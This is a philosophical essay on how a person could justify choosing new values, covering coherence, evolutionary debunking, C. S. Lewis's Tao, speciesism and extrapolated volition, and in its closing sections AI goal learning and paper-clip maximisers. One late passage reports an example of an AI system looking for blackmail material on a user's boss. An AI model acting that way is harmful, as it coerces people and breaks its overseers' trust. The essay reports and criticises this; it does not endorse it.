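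These studies don't show how often real people would agree, because the links between sentences are random, the agents never talk to each other, and no commitment is more credible than another. The topics are also very small, whereas a reconstruction of Thomson's article needs 25 sentences, which allow 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, possible sets of commitments. Freivogel and Cacean conclude that the results depend too much on the details of each setup to support general claims about the models. Baumgaertner and Lassiter, whose simulated agents seldom agreed, used a different model and guaranteed that each agent would reach an equilibrium of its own.

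Freivogel replies to the objection by accepting pluralism, the view that people can be justified in holding different equilibria. He adds that people who reach drastically different equilibria should doubt whether they have finished, and think again. This is sensible, though nobody has shown that further thought would lead them to agree. Pluralism is easy to accept about how Ingrid should spend her evenings, but harder when she and a colleague reach opposite conclusions about which of two families should have a flat. Each conclusion may be justified for the official who reached it, but the family that loses is entitled to ask why the outcome should depend on which official was on duty.

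### Caligula

The pluralist must also consider people much worse than a colleague with different views on housing. In 1999 the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. This Caligula makes no mistakes of fact or logic and has no hidden sympathies that an argument could appeal to.

Gibbard was criticising Christine Korsgaard, who argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that morality follows from being an agent at all. Her argument is roughly this:

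1. To act for a reason, a person has to endorse something as a reason.
2. So anyone who acts for reasons must value her own capacity to endorse them, which Korsgaard calls her humanity.
3. Other people have the same capacity.
4. So she must value their humanity as well.

If the argument worked, Ingrid could recover some moral values just by noticing that she acts for reasons. But Caligula can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. He may value his capacity because it is his, as people value their own savings without valuing everyone's. Korsgaard answers that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public by nature, so nobody can have purely private ones. This doesn't seem to be enough, because Caligula understands why his victims want him to stop and uses that understanding to choose his methods.

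Sharon Street discusses the example of an ideally coherent Caligula in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values, given the facts, so she accepts that this Caligula would have most reason to torture people.

Street tries to make this easier to believe by looking more closely at what the example requires. When people hear of someone who loves cruelty, they tend to picture an ordinary cruel man, who usually wants friends, resents being hurt, and makes excuses for what he does. If he thought his values through, they would give him reasons to stop. Someone with no such values would have a mind very unlike that of any human being. Street's view also doesn't oblige anyone to put up with such a man. Ingrid cares about his victims, so she has a reason to lock him up, whether or not he has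 a reason to cooperate.

Realists about value think this misses what is wrong with Caligula. They think his victims' suffering gives him a reason to stop even if he doesn't care about it, and that he is making a mistake, however coherent he is. Derek Parfit gave a related argument in *On What Matters* (2011). If all reasons depend on what people want, then someone who didn't mind the prospect of his own future agony might have no reason to avoid it, and Parfit thought this was plainly false.

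Many people will share Parfit's reaction, and it deserves some weight as a considered judgement. It won't move Caligula, who doesn't share it, but a realist never promised to persuade him. Whether the realists or Street is right, coherence can't justify a value system to everyone. If the realists are right, Caligula's coherence doesn't justify his values at all. If Street is right, it justifies them only for him, and his victims still have no reason to accept them. Realists claim that something else could justify a value system to everyone, but they then have to explain how anyone would know about it.

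### The Darwinian dilemma

Ingrid began to doubt L, F and H when she noticed where they came from. Street (2006) raised a similar doubt on a much larger scale in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argued that evolution has had an enormous influence on what people value, and that realists can't satisfactorily explain how this influence is related to the truths they believe in.

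Loyalty to relatives is an obvious example. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that, under certain assumptions, a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

rB > C,

where B is the benefit to the relative and C the cost to the helper, both in terms of offspring, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so helping a brother pays off in evolutionary terms if he gains more than twice what the helper loses. For a cousin, r is 1/8 and the gain must be more than eight times the loss. Hamilton's rule makes no mention of whether people ought to help their brothers, and a tendency to think so could have spread either way.

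If realists say that evolutionary pressures have no relation to moral truth, then it is a remarkable coincidence if any of people's moral beliefs are true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the winds and tides determine the boat's course. The boat could get there, but it probably won't. Realists may answer that people have since corrected their moral beliefs through careful thought. Street replies that people can test evaluative judgements only against other evaluative judgements, so if evolution distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones people use to make corrections. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on reflective equilibrium to find the kind of moral truths realists believe in.

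Realists could say instead that evolution and moral truth are related, because ancestors who recognised moral truths left more descendants. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a better one is that creatures that felt they had a reason to feed their children fed them, and so had more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was accurate. This explanation is simpler, since it doesn't need moral truths. It is also clearer, because the realist still has to say why recognising such truths would help anyone reproduce. And it explains more, such as why people tend to think they owe more to their children than to strangers.

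Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the realist's hypothesis fail. The hypothesis is most promising if moral truths are closely connected to facts about cooperation or welfare, which affect survival. For example, someone who can tell which neighbours keep their bargains has an advantage over someone who can't. But a realist who argues this way also has to show that these facts are moral truths whatever anyone thinks of them, and she will probably rely on her moral judgements to do so.

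Arithmetic provides an example of a more convincing case. If two lions enter a cave and one comes out, a person who believes that two minus one is zero may walk in and die. Explaining why the correct belief helped requires mentioning the lion still inside. Richard Joyce draws this kind of contrast between mathematical and moral beliefs in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). One can explain why it helped people to believe they had duties to their children without assuming that those duties existed.

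Street concludes that realism is false, not that people should give up their values. She thinks antirealists can accept everything biologists say about the origins of values, because antirealists hold that evaluative truths depend on people's attitudes. If she is right, Ingrid's discovery about her upbringing isn't a reason to distrust her values. L, F and H came from her family and her teacher, who inherited certain tendencies from their ancestors, but she still has to reason from these values. A drawback of this view is that it applies equally to Caligula, who also has to reason from the values he has.

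### Debunking some values and debunking all of them

A debunking argument discredits a belief by explaining where it came from. Joyce's example is a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns she has taken the pill should stop trusting the belief, even before she knows whether it is false. She can then check it in a history book.

Singer uses debunking selectively. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005) he discusses experiments by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who scanned people's brains while they considered trolley problems and similar cases. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people thought about pushing someone off a bridge than about throwing a switch. Singer's explanation is that for most of human history people could only harm one another at close range, by hitting or pushing, and evolution gave them a strong reaction against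 it. Switches and trolleys are too recent to provoke the same reaction. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or became possible only recently, so he discards the judgement that it is wrong to push one person off the bridge to save five, but keeps the judgement that five deaths are worse than one.

In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer extended this to a principle from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Evolution easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but less easily why anyone would think she should care equally about distant strangers, who will never return the favour. So they argue that evolutionary explanations undermine rival principles but not impartial benevolence. Ingrid might likewise drop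 L because of Hamilton's rule and keep F.

The philosopher Selim Berker argued in 2009 that Singer's argument depends on the judgement that the distance between killer and victim is morally irrelevant, and that someone who accepts this judgement doesn't need the brain scans. Guy Kahane pointed out in 2011 that impartial benevolence requires promoting everyone's good but doesn't specify what is good for them. If the answer is pleasure and the absence of pain, evolution explains very well why people think so. Besides, a judgement that evolution doesn't explain may come from a source that is no more reliable, such as the schoolteacher Ingrid got F from.

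Selective debunking can still be reasonable. Suppose Ingrid finds that she rates applicants higher when she has just had lunch. She has good grounds to discount those ratings, because she is sure that her lunch has nothing to do with their need for a flat. Her other values serve the same purpose as the history book. But she can't present the result as coming from biology or psychology alone, since she needs F to conclude that lunch is irrelevant.

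Global debunking applies the argument to every value, so there is no equivalent of the history book to check them against. Ingrid would have to put aside L, F and H, along with benevolence and anything else she might use to find replacements. She would end up in the same position as in wholesale revision, though an argument would have led her there.

Katia Vavova objected in "Debunking Evolutionary Debunking" (2014) that the argument undermines itself at this point. To show that evolution has probably led people astray, one needs some idea of what is morally true. If all that mattered were having as many descendants as possible, evolution would have been a very good guide. A person who has suspended all her evaluative beliefs can't say whether that is what matters, so she can't say that she is probably mistaken. If she may use those beliefs, she will find that evolution led people to think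 that pain is bad and that children need care, and conclude that it guided them quite well.

A defender of global debunking could argue that she doesn't need to know the moral truth to see that finding it would take luck, because countless value systems are possible and evolution shaped ours for reasons unrelated to their truth. This argument has some force, but it assumes that the moral truth could have been any of many possibilities. Many realists think the basic moral truths could not have been different. If so, it isn't obvious in what sense people are lucky to believe them, and the luck would have to lie in people having evolved to do so.

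The argument may also apply beyond ethics. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that Street's reasoning would equally refute realism about reasons for belief, which many philosophers find much harder to give up. Evolution presumably shaped people's sense of good evidence too. Street accepted the parallel in a 2009 paper and defended antirealism about both. Someone who isn't prepared to follow her has reason to be wary of global debunking. If it took away every epistemic value as well, Ingrid would have no reason to believe the biology that the argument started from.

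### Using one moral truth to vouch for others

David Enoch offers realists a way to accept that evolution shaped people's values and deny that the match with the truth would be a coincidence. In outline, his argument in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) is:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Evolution favoured creatures that valued things that helped them survive.
3. So these creatures tended to value things that really were good.

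Philosophers call this a third-factor reply because a third factor, survival, is connected to both the moral beliefs and the moral truth, though neither produced the other. This explains why people's moral beliefs would start out roughly right, and careful thought could then improve them.

Critics such as Street object that Enoch's argument begs the question, because its first step is an evaluative judgement of the kind whose reliability is in doubt. Philosophers of a species whose reproductive success depended on revenge would find a parallel argument just as convincing: revenge is good, evolution favoured creatures that valued it, and so they evolved to value what really is good.

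Third-factor theorists answer that any defense of a basic source of belief is circular. Nobody can show that eyesight is reliable, for example, without looking at something. If such circularity always made beliefs unjustified, people would have to give up their beliefs about tables as well as those about survival.

The comparison is fair up to a point, but eyesight has passed tests that it could have failed. By studying optics and the eye, people discovered that sight misleads them about sticks in water and colours in dim light. They could have discovered that it misled them about nearly everything. It is hard to see how the third-factor argument could have shown its proponents' values to be unreliable, since it assumes a value that evolution gave them.

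I think Enoch's reply is still useful to someone who already believes that survival is good, because she can learn from it that evolution gives her no special reason to give up that belief. It can't help a person with no evaluative beliefs decide which to adopt, because she can't accept its first step. Ingrid can therefore use the reply while she still holds L, F and H, but not once she has suspended them.

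### Whether values have to be coherent

The objections about credibility and about Caligula are each enough to show that coherence alone doesn't justify a value system, at least not to everyone the system affects. Coherence often can't even select a single system, because several equilibria may be possible. The Darwinian dilemma applies more narrowly, to people who hope coherence will lead them to truths independent of what anyone values. It doesn't affect Street's kind of justification.

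Anyone who wants to live by a value system still needs it to be consistent about the cases they face. If Ingrid's values contradict each other about her brother's flat, she will have to decide on some other basis.

But becoming more coherent doesn't always make a person's values better. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. Everything he has learned about right and wrong supports that belief, and only his sympathy for Jim opposes it. When he gets the chance to hand Jim over, he finds he can't do it, and blames himself for being weak. In 1974, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett took the case to show that sympathy can be a better guide than a bad morality. Huck could have made his values coherent by rejecting slavery, but it would have been much simpler to stop caring about Jim, because rejecting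 slavery would have meant revising nearly everything he had been taught.

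## Human values as the standard of selection

Huck's sympathy guided him better than the morality he had learned, and most people have sympathy. Ingrid might therefore judge a value system by how well it fits human-derived values, which come from human practice, tradition or psychology, as well as by whether it is coherent.

### Material, limit and judge

Someone who says that new values should come from human ones could mean three quite different things.

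Ingrid could use human values as material for her new values. She might get D from watching how good parents treat their children, and M from stories about kings who spared their enemies. This needs little defence, because she can only consider values that she has come across or can put together from what she knows. She can use human values this way without approving of them or giving them any authority.

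She could also use human values as a limit, and reject any system that almost everyone would find monstrous, such as Caligula's. She would have to explain why anything beyond that limit is unacceptable. She might say that she is surer that torturing people for fun is wrong than she is of any argument for it, or that other people have to live with whatever she becomes. But a limit based on present opinion may exclude improvements. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an online encyclopedia article, gives the example of ancient Greeks who have to tell a superintelligence what to aim for. They might have asked it to promote the personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle.

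Alternatively, she could use human values to choose between the candidates. This role is the hardest to defend, because she would have to show that human values have authority over all the candidates and say which human values she means. Revenge is as much a human value as mercy, and it is common in the Icelandic sagas. If every human value counts, some will support {D, M, K} and others will support the system of honour, self-reliance and revenge. If only the better ones count, she needs another standard to identify them.

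### Lewis's innovator

The writer C. S. Lewis moved from the first of these roles to the third in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He attacked a school textbook whose authors claimed that someone who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing her own feelings. Lewis thought such people were sceptical about traditional values but not nearly sceptical enough about the values of their own circle. He called traditional morality the Tao, or "the Way", and believed that the Chinese, Greek, Jewish and Christian traditions, among others, largely share it.

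Lewis imagines an innovator who dismisses the nobility of dying for others as mere sentiment and looks for a more realistic reason to do it, such as its usefulness to the community. But a soldier can agree that his death would be useful to others and still ask why he should be the one to die. "This will preserve society" is no reason for him to act unless society ought to be preserved.

The innovator might then appeal to an instinct to preserve the species. Lewis answers that instincts conflict, so people need some other standard to decide which to obey. He also doubts that this instinct exists. He thinks parents instead have a natural impulse to protect their children and grandchildren, which weakens the further ahead they look.

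The whole argument goes roughly like this:

1. Facts alone never tell anyone what to do.
2. Instincts don't either, since people need a standard for choosing among them.
3. So the innovator must have got his values from the Tao.
4. If the parts of the Tao that he rejects have no authority, neither do the parts he keeps.
5. So he has to accept all of it or none of it.

Lewis gives several examples of the selection he objects to. One innovator cares about posterity but not about his ancestors, although traditional morality includes duties to both. Another wants to feed and clothe everyone, and will break promises and treat people unjustly to do it. A nationalist keeps the traditional duty to his own people but drops the demands of justice that used to limit it.

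### Whether keeping one inherited value means keeping them all

Step 4 is the weak one because it assumes that the innovator's values get their authority from belonging to the Tao, when the source of a value may not be what justifies it. Suppose Ingrid learned from her grandmother that seven times eight is fifty-six and that black cats bring bad luck. She can reject the superstition and keep the arithmetic, because the arithmetic is correct regardless of who taught it to her. Values are harder to check than arithmetic, but she can at least check each one against the others.

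Lewis himself allows something like this. He admits that traditional moralities contain contradictions and some absurdities, and he compares a legitimate reformer to a poet who changes a language out of love for it. The reformer may reject a precept by showing that it conflicts with one its defenders consider more fundamental. Like the innovator, he then keeps some parts of the Tao and rejects others, but he has a reason his opponents can recognise. So Lewis is entitled to ask the innovator for a reason, but not to conclude that the innovator couldn't have one.

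This request is a serious problem for anyone whose objection to one value applies equally to the values she keeps. If Ingrid rejects L only because her family trained her to have it, she can't consistently keep F, which a schoolteacher trained her to have. If she rejects L because nobody can prove it, she has to reject F too. But if she rejects L because it leads officials to cheat strangers, her objection doesn't apply to F. Lewis's argument works well against people who use a general doubt about values to reject only the ones they dislike.

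The argument also requires a single Tao, as the philosopher Phillip Goggans, who admires the book, acknowledges. He says that other people look at the same history and see only conflict and confusion. Jordan (2008) complains in *The Invention of Man* that Lewis gives no evidence for the Tao. This is a little unfair, since Lewis collected precepts from many cultures in an appendix, but a list of agreements can't show how much the cultures disagree. If they disagree about a good deal, parts of traditional morality contradict each other, so nobody can accept all of it. Putnam's objection avoids this difficulty, since it requires only that each person start from some tradition.

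### Whether anyone can invent a value

Lewis also claims that people can no more invent a new value than imagine a new primary colour. He thinks any value that looks new is a fragment of the Tao, taken out of context and exaggerated.

This is hard to test without knowing how different a value has to be to count as new. Ingrid's fairness to people who don't exist yet extends an older fairness. But Ammann argued that Ingrid could equally well have restricted fairness to the living, so her old values didn't determine her choice. Lewis could reply that she still made her value from old materials. That seems true, but people also use old words to write English sentences that nobody has written before.

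Lewis's claim that nobody can invent a value implies that the first people to value justice recognised something that was already there. He accepts this, since he thinks the basic precepts of the Tao are as self-evident as axioms. Someone who thinks people came to care about justice through evolution and custom will say that new values have appeared before and could appear again. So Lewis's claim depends on moral realism and can't be used to support it.

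Even if Lewis is right about human minds, a different kind of mind might have values that no human tradition contains. The comparison with colour allows for this, because some birds can see ultraviolet light, and people can't imagine what it looks like to them.

### Lewis's Conditioners

Lewis admits that his argument does not rule out giving up the idea of value altogether and simply doing as one likes. In his last lecture he imagines planners, whom he calls the Conditioners, with the power to give future generations any conscience they choose. The Conditioners might feel at first that they have a duty to do people good, but they also have to decide whether people should go on having a sense of duty. "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge," Lewis writes. He concludes that the Conditioners will be able to act only on their strongest impulse at the time.

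This is one of the clearest descriptions of strict wholesale revision, although the Conditioners are choosing values for other people. It doesn't quite show that they have to suspend their own. A Conditioner who values honesty and kindness could use those values to decide whether future people would be better off honest. He would beg the question only if he had to justify his values to someone who didn't share them. Lewis thinks a Conditioner can't rely on values he knows how to manufacture, but that is a debunking argument, and knowing how people acquire a value doesn't by itself discredit it.

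Jordan thinks Lewis is wrong to offer only two guides, the Tao and momentary impulse. He argues that even the strength of an impulse depends on a person's other motives, so nobody acts from outside all of them. Jordan's example is a man who loves chocolate and could remove the desire. The man could find out why he likes chocolate, what part it has played in his life, how the desire evolved, and what eating it does to him and the environment. He would then decide with his whole mind and not just on a momentary impulse.

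This is good advice for anyone who still has values. But Jordan also suggests that people could use the technology to become more human by strengthening whatever they consider distinctively human. That would make them kinder if they chose benevolence, but more warlike if they chose conquest. Jordan recognises that everything depends on the person's state of mind when they decide. The man can learn his motives through self-knowledge, but he still has to judge by them.

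### Williams and the charge of speciesism

Using human values as the standard may look like favouritism. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). According to *Science and Speciesism*, he credited the term to Richard Ryder and used it for a bias towards the interests of one's own species. He compares this bias to racism and sexism. In a passage quoted in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Singer says that equality between people is a moral ideal that doesn't depend on their intelligence or strength. He argues that a difference in species doesn't make an animal's pain matter less, just as a difference in ability doesn't make one person's pain matter less than another's.

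Bernard Williams replied in his posthumous essay "The Human Prejudice", which *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains and defends. Williams thinks nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He thinks it is enough that human beings are important to us. When critics say that what really matters is being rational or able to suffer, he asks why. If they answer that people care about these properties, then people care about being human too. If they answer that a world with these properties is simply better, they are relying again on the idea of cosmic importance.

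Some critics appeal instead to an ideal observer, who takes in the suffering of every creature impartially. Williams says that taking in all that suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would want to destroy the planet. This doesn't seem to follow, because the observer could also take in every creature's pleasure, or could know about the suffering without feeling it.

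Williams also denies that favouring humans works the way racism does. Racists usually either give no reason for discriminating or invent a false one, for instance about intelligence. People who favour humans treat "it's a human being" as a reason in itself. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected in 2010 that this difference is only accidental, since a racist could also treat race as a basic reason. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and never claimed that the difference proves that favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

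Grau reads Williams correctly, but Savulescu's example of the racist is still a problem for anyone trying to justify a value. Williams would have to say why being human is a better basic reason than being white. He could appeal to fairness or sympathy, which are human values, but a defender of animals can then use the same values to argue against favouring humans. Williams would not object to her method, since he thinks extending sympathy to animals is itself a human disposition.

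Savulescu also points out that someone who values rationality or the absence of suffering needn't believe in a cosmic order. Grau accepts this, but says that such a person has no firmer foundation than someone who values humanity. If so, their foundations are equally firm, and Williams's argument gives neither person a reason to adopt the other's values.

The essay ends with a story about aliens who are wiser than humans and decide that the universe would be better without humans, or at least without human prejudices. Williams thinks that people could resist out of loyalty to their species, as a small nation might resist being absorbed by a larger one, and that the only question left would be which side you are on. In the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), Singer answered that people ask this question in wars to make any doubt look like treason. Singer has a point, since the aliens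 might have good arguments. But if they propose to kill everyone, Ingrid can defend her neighbours without first refuting the aliens' theory of value.

On Williams's position, Ingrid can use human values without first justifying them from outside human life. But judging from a human point of view is different from judging in favour of humans. Singer's impartiality, for example, is also a value that people hold. So Williams can support using human values as the standard, for people who already care about them, but he doesn't tell Ingrid which ones to use. The aliens, who presumably have a loyalty of their own, could defend their values in the same way.

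### Extrapolated volition

Many of people's actual values rest on ignorance or spite. One response is to judge by the values people would have if they thought better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, calls these a person's extrapolated volition. In an example from Arbital's article, a friend asks you for orange juice from the fridge, but you find only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think she would want it if she knew what was in the fridge.

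Yudkowsky extrapolates in three main directions:

- The person knows more about the facts and about what her actions will lead to.
- She considers more arguments and judges better whether they are valid. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.
- She understands herself better, and perhaps has more self-control. A man who wants to ban green shoes, and thinks he means well, might change his mind if he could see how bitter he feels towards people who wear them.

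The article then presents a theory of what "right" means, in which rightness is the result of a calculation that takes in a person's present values and every valid argument that might change them. Nobody can complete the calculation, so people can be wrong about what is right. Counting apples is a vastly simpler example. Six apples on a table aren't labelled with their number, but there would still be six if a pill made you count seven. Similarly, a pill that made you want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, because the calculation starts from the mind you have now.

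This gives Ingrid a reason to refuse the pill that would make her vengeful, unless better reflection on her present values would recommend revenge. But the theory ties what is right to a particular person at a particular moment. After taking the pill, she would say that revenge was right, and "right" would then refer to the result of extrapolating her new mind. She might not be disagreeing with her earlier self. The same may be true of Ingrid and the recruit in the sect, unless their extrapolations agree.

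### Choosing the idealisation

The article leaves open two questions about how to extrapolate. One is which parts of a person should control the others. At her desk, Ingrid thinks of loyalty as an impulse she ought to restrain, but at her brother's kitchen table she thinks the same of her strictness as an official. Giving her more self-control won't help until someone decides which of the two should control the other.

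The other question is which arguments are valid and which merely change people's minds. Arbital's extreme case is a pattern of rotating spirals that alters a brain directly. The spirals are easy to rule out, but a moving film, a charismatic preacher or ten years in a monastery is harder to decide about. Deciding which influences to allow requires a judgement about what counts as a good way to change one's values.

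The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a general argument of this kind in "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021). He discusses the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. There are many ways to idealise someone, and they may lead to different values. She can't choose between them by asking her idealised self which way is best, because she would first have to decide which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith concludes that a person can choose to treat the results of some process as authoritative, but she shouldn't expect to find a process whose authority is already settled.

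Suppose we imagine two versions of Ingrid, one who spends a thousand years reading moral philosophy and one who spends them looking after sick children. The first comes to think that strangers matter as much as relatives, and the second that nobody can understand this question without loving someone in particular. Each recommends the kind of life that shaped her. The actual Ingrid has to choose between them using the values she has now, or else pick arbitrarily.

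Idealisation would give her a clear answer if every reasonable method led to the same values. Some mathematics in Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, makes it easier to see what this would take. Goertzel wants artificial agents to be able to change themselves without their goals drifting too far or too fast, and uses a standard result called the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be a rule for revising a state, and let d measure the distance between states. If there is a number c below 1 such that

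d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

for every pair of states x and y, then repeating F leads from any starting point to the same final state, where F changes nothing. (The theorem also requires that the space of states have no gaps.)

Suppose Ingrid gives loyalty a weight x, between 0 and 1, and each round of reflection replaces x with 0.5x + 0.2. If x starts at 0.9, it goes to 0.65, 0.525 and 0.4625. If it starts at 0.1, it goes to 0.25, 0.325 and 0.3625. Either way it approaches 0.4, so the weight she got from her upbringing makes no difference in the end. But if the rule had been 0.5x + 0.4, x would have approached 0.8 from every starting point. Agreement between people who use the same rule shows only that the rule brings them together, so they would still have to justify the rule.

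Yudkowsky also proposed a version for all of humanity, coherent extrapolated volition, based on what people would agree on if they knew more and had thought and talked together for longer. Goertzel likes the idea but notes that neither it nor reflective equilibrium has a very precise definition.

Idealised human values may work better for ruling out new values than for choosing among them. People who disagree about how to idealise Ingrid could still agree that hardly any method would lead her to Caligula's values. Arbital's article similarly argues that people, however confused they are about what is good, can be fairly sure there is more to it than having as many paper clips as possible.

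### An agent that learns its goals from its makers

The discussion so far has been about human agents, but Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that even an artificial agent built to make paper clips might come to respect human values, because it would have to learn what its goal was.

No programmer could specify such a goal completely, so the machine would have to work out whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. But Petersen sees a difficulty in learning a final goal, which he calls Hume's dilemma. A reason for changing the goal would have to come from a deeper goal, and a change without a reason wouldn't be learning. The dilemma is close to Totschnig's finality argument.

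Petersen answers that people often begin with a vague aim and find out what it amounts to by making it more specific. Scrooge might always have wanted to be happy, but that barely explains why he came to prefer good company to money. Petersen thinks the standard for this kind of learning is overall coherence among an agent's goals and beliefs, which he considers too formal to be a goal itself. Putnam would still call coherence a value, but that is not much of a problem here, since the machine isn't trying to begin without values.

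Petersen then argues from coherence to ethics:

1. A coherent agent makes plans that its future self will carry out and not undo.
2. Software can copy and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a distinct successor with the same goals.
3. The machine therefore belongs to a series of agents connected by their goals. Bostrom calls such a series a "teleological thread".
4. The thread also runs backwards, to the people who designed the machine and gave it its goal.
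5. To find out what its goal is, the machine should therefore consider what they wanted.
6. Its designers' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's, so it will look for coherence among everyone's goals, which is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen supports step 1 with Sharon Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will care and try to cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks that someone so divided hardly counts as a single agent.

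Step 5 is plausible while the goal is still vague. If the machine doesn't know whether a clip that could never hold paper counts, it makes sense to ask why anyone wanted clips. Ingrid could do something similar with L. When she learned that her brother wasn't her biological relative, she might have asked what her parents were trying to teach her. If they wanted their children to be able to rely on each other, she would have a reason to keep treating him as her brother.

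But it is a reason only if she sees her loyalty as a continuation of theirs. A farmer may want his children to keep the farm without wanting to live as his own parents wished. Likewise, an agent can want its successors to serve its goals while being indifferent to its predecessors' goals. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, and many decide to have none. Designers, unlike natural selection, have intentions, but an agent can understand what its designers intended for it without wanting the same thing.

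Another problem with step 6 is that the absence of a sharp line between two things doesn't make them equally important. There is no sharp line between Ingrid's close relatives and her distant ones, but she can still give the close ones more weight. Petersen deals with the case of a malicious designer by saying that the machine would see that she too was part of a wider human thread. It might, but it could also find her goals coherent enough on their own.

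Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, and he accepts that his argument may fail for a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify in advance. Totschnig's point that even technical terms may need reinterpreting doesn't help much in that case, because it gives the machine no reason to reinterpret its goal in our favour.

### Agents that don't share human values

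Dung argued that a machine might understand morality very well without caring about it. Knowing what people value would then give it no reason to adopt their values, just as knowing what would please the sect gives Ingrid no reason to join.

The Arbital article accepts that a paper-clip maximiser makes no mistake when it goes on making clips. Many people feel that a valid moral argument ought to persuade anyone who isn't making a mistake. The article recommends giving up that feeling, rather than concluding that there are no valid moral arguments or that the machine must be irrational. On its theory, the machine agrees or disagrees with no one about what is right, and does something else because it doesn't care about doing what is right.

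This is consistent, but it puts the machine in the same position as Caligula on Street's view. People have good reason to stop it, though it may have no reason of its own to stop. A defender of moral truth might hope that the true standard would give it one, but *What might superintelligences value?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, warns that it would be anthropocentric to expect even a true standard to favour us. If every rational agent came to recognise some cosmic purpose, people might be irrelevant to it. Moral truth and human values are rival standards for selecting values, and an argument for one doesn't support the other.

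### Whether artificial systems have values to choose by

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) denies that present AI systems could choose their own goals. In his account, values come from life. A living thing has to keep producing and repairing itself or it will die, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad. Evolution has given organisms internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry rejects the poison before the poison can kill it. Human beings have a huge number of these mechanisms, and learning, concepts and social norms add more. People can set their own goals by weighing what these mechanisms favour.

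An AI system doesn't maintain itself in this way. If the power fails, it stops and does nothing to restore it. Heylighen concludes that it has "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, and that it can only form goals that serve the ones its users give it. He is thinking mainly of large language models, which learn to predict how human texts continue. He argues that they absorb human values in the process, because most authors write what their readers will find acceptable. Given "Killing innocent people is", a model will probably continue with something like "wrong". On this view, human values are both what such a system is built from and the only standard for judging it, since it has no others.

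Heylighen is too confident that the values a model absorbs will be good. People have written many texts in praise of revenge, and a model that predicts human writing can continue those texts too. He describes how a system might try to save a user's job by looking for information to blackmail the user's boss, and says that developers need to train it not to. If human texts reliably taught good values, this extra training would be less necessary.

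He also argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in practice, because an agent needs values to know what is worth thinking about. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player who tried to consider everything would face 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. Ingrid would face a similar problem even if she considered only 24 possible values and gave each no weight, a little or a lot. There would be 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, value systems, and examining one every second would take her nearly 9,000 years. If she has suspended all her values, she has no reason to begin with one system rather than another. She could take a random sample, but then chance would decide which systems she considered.

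It is less clear that an agent has to be alive to have values. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and by that definition a system with stable acquired preferences has values. He means that such a system's values lack the persistence and force that a body gives to human values. But needing food doesn't explain why Ingrid should be fair to strangers, and she acquired F from a schoolteacher. If an artificial system had a standing commitment to fairness and took it as a reason for acting, it would have a value in the sense that matters for choosing other values. Present systems may have no such commitments, but we can't conclude that just because they don't eat or repair themselves.
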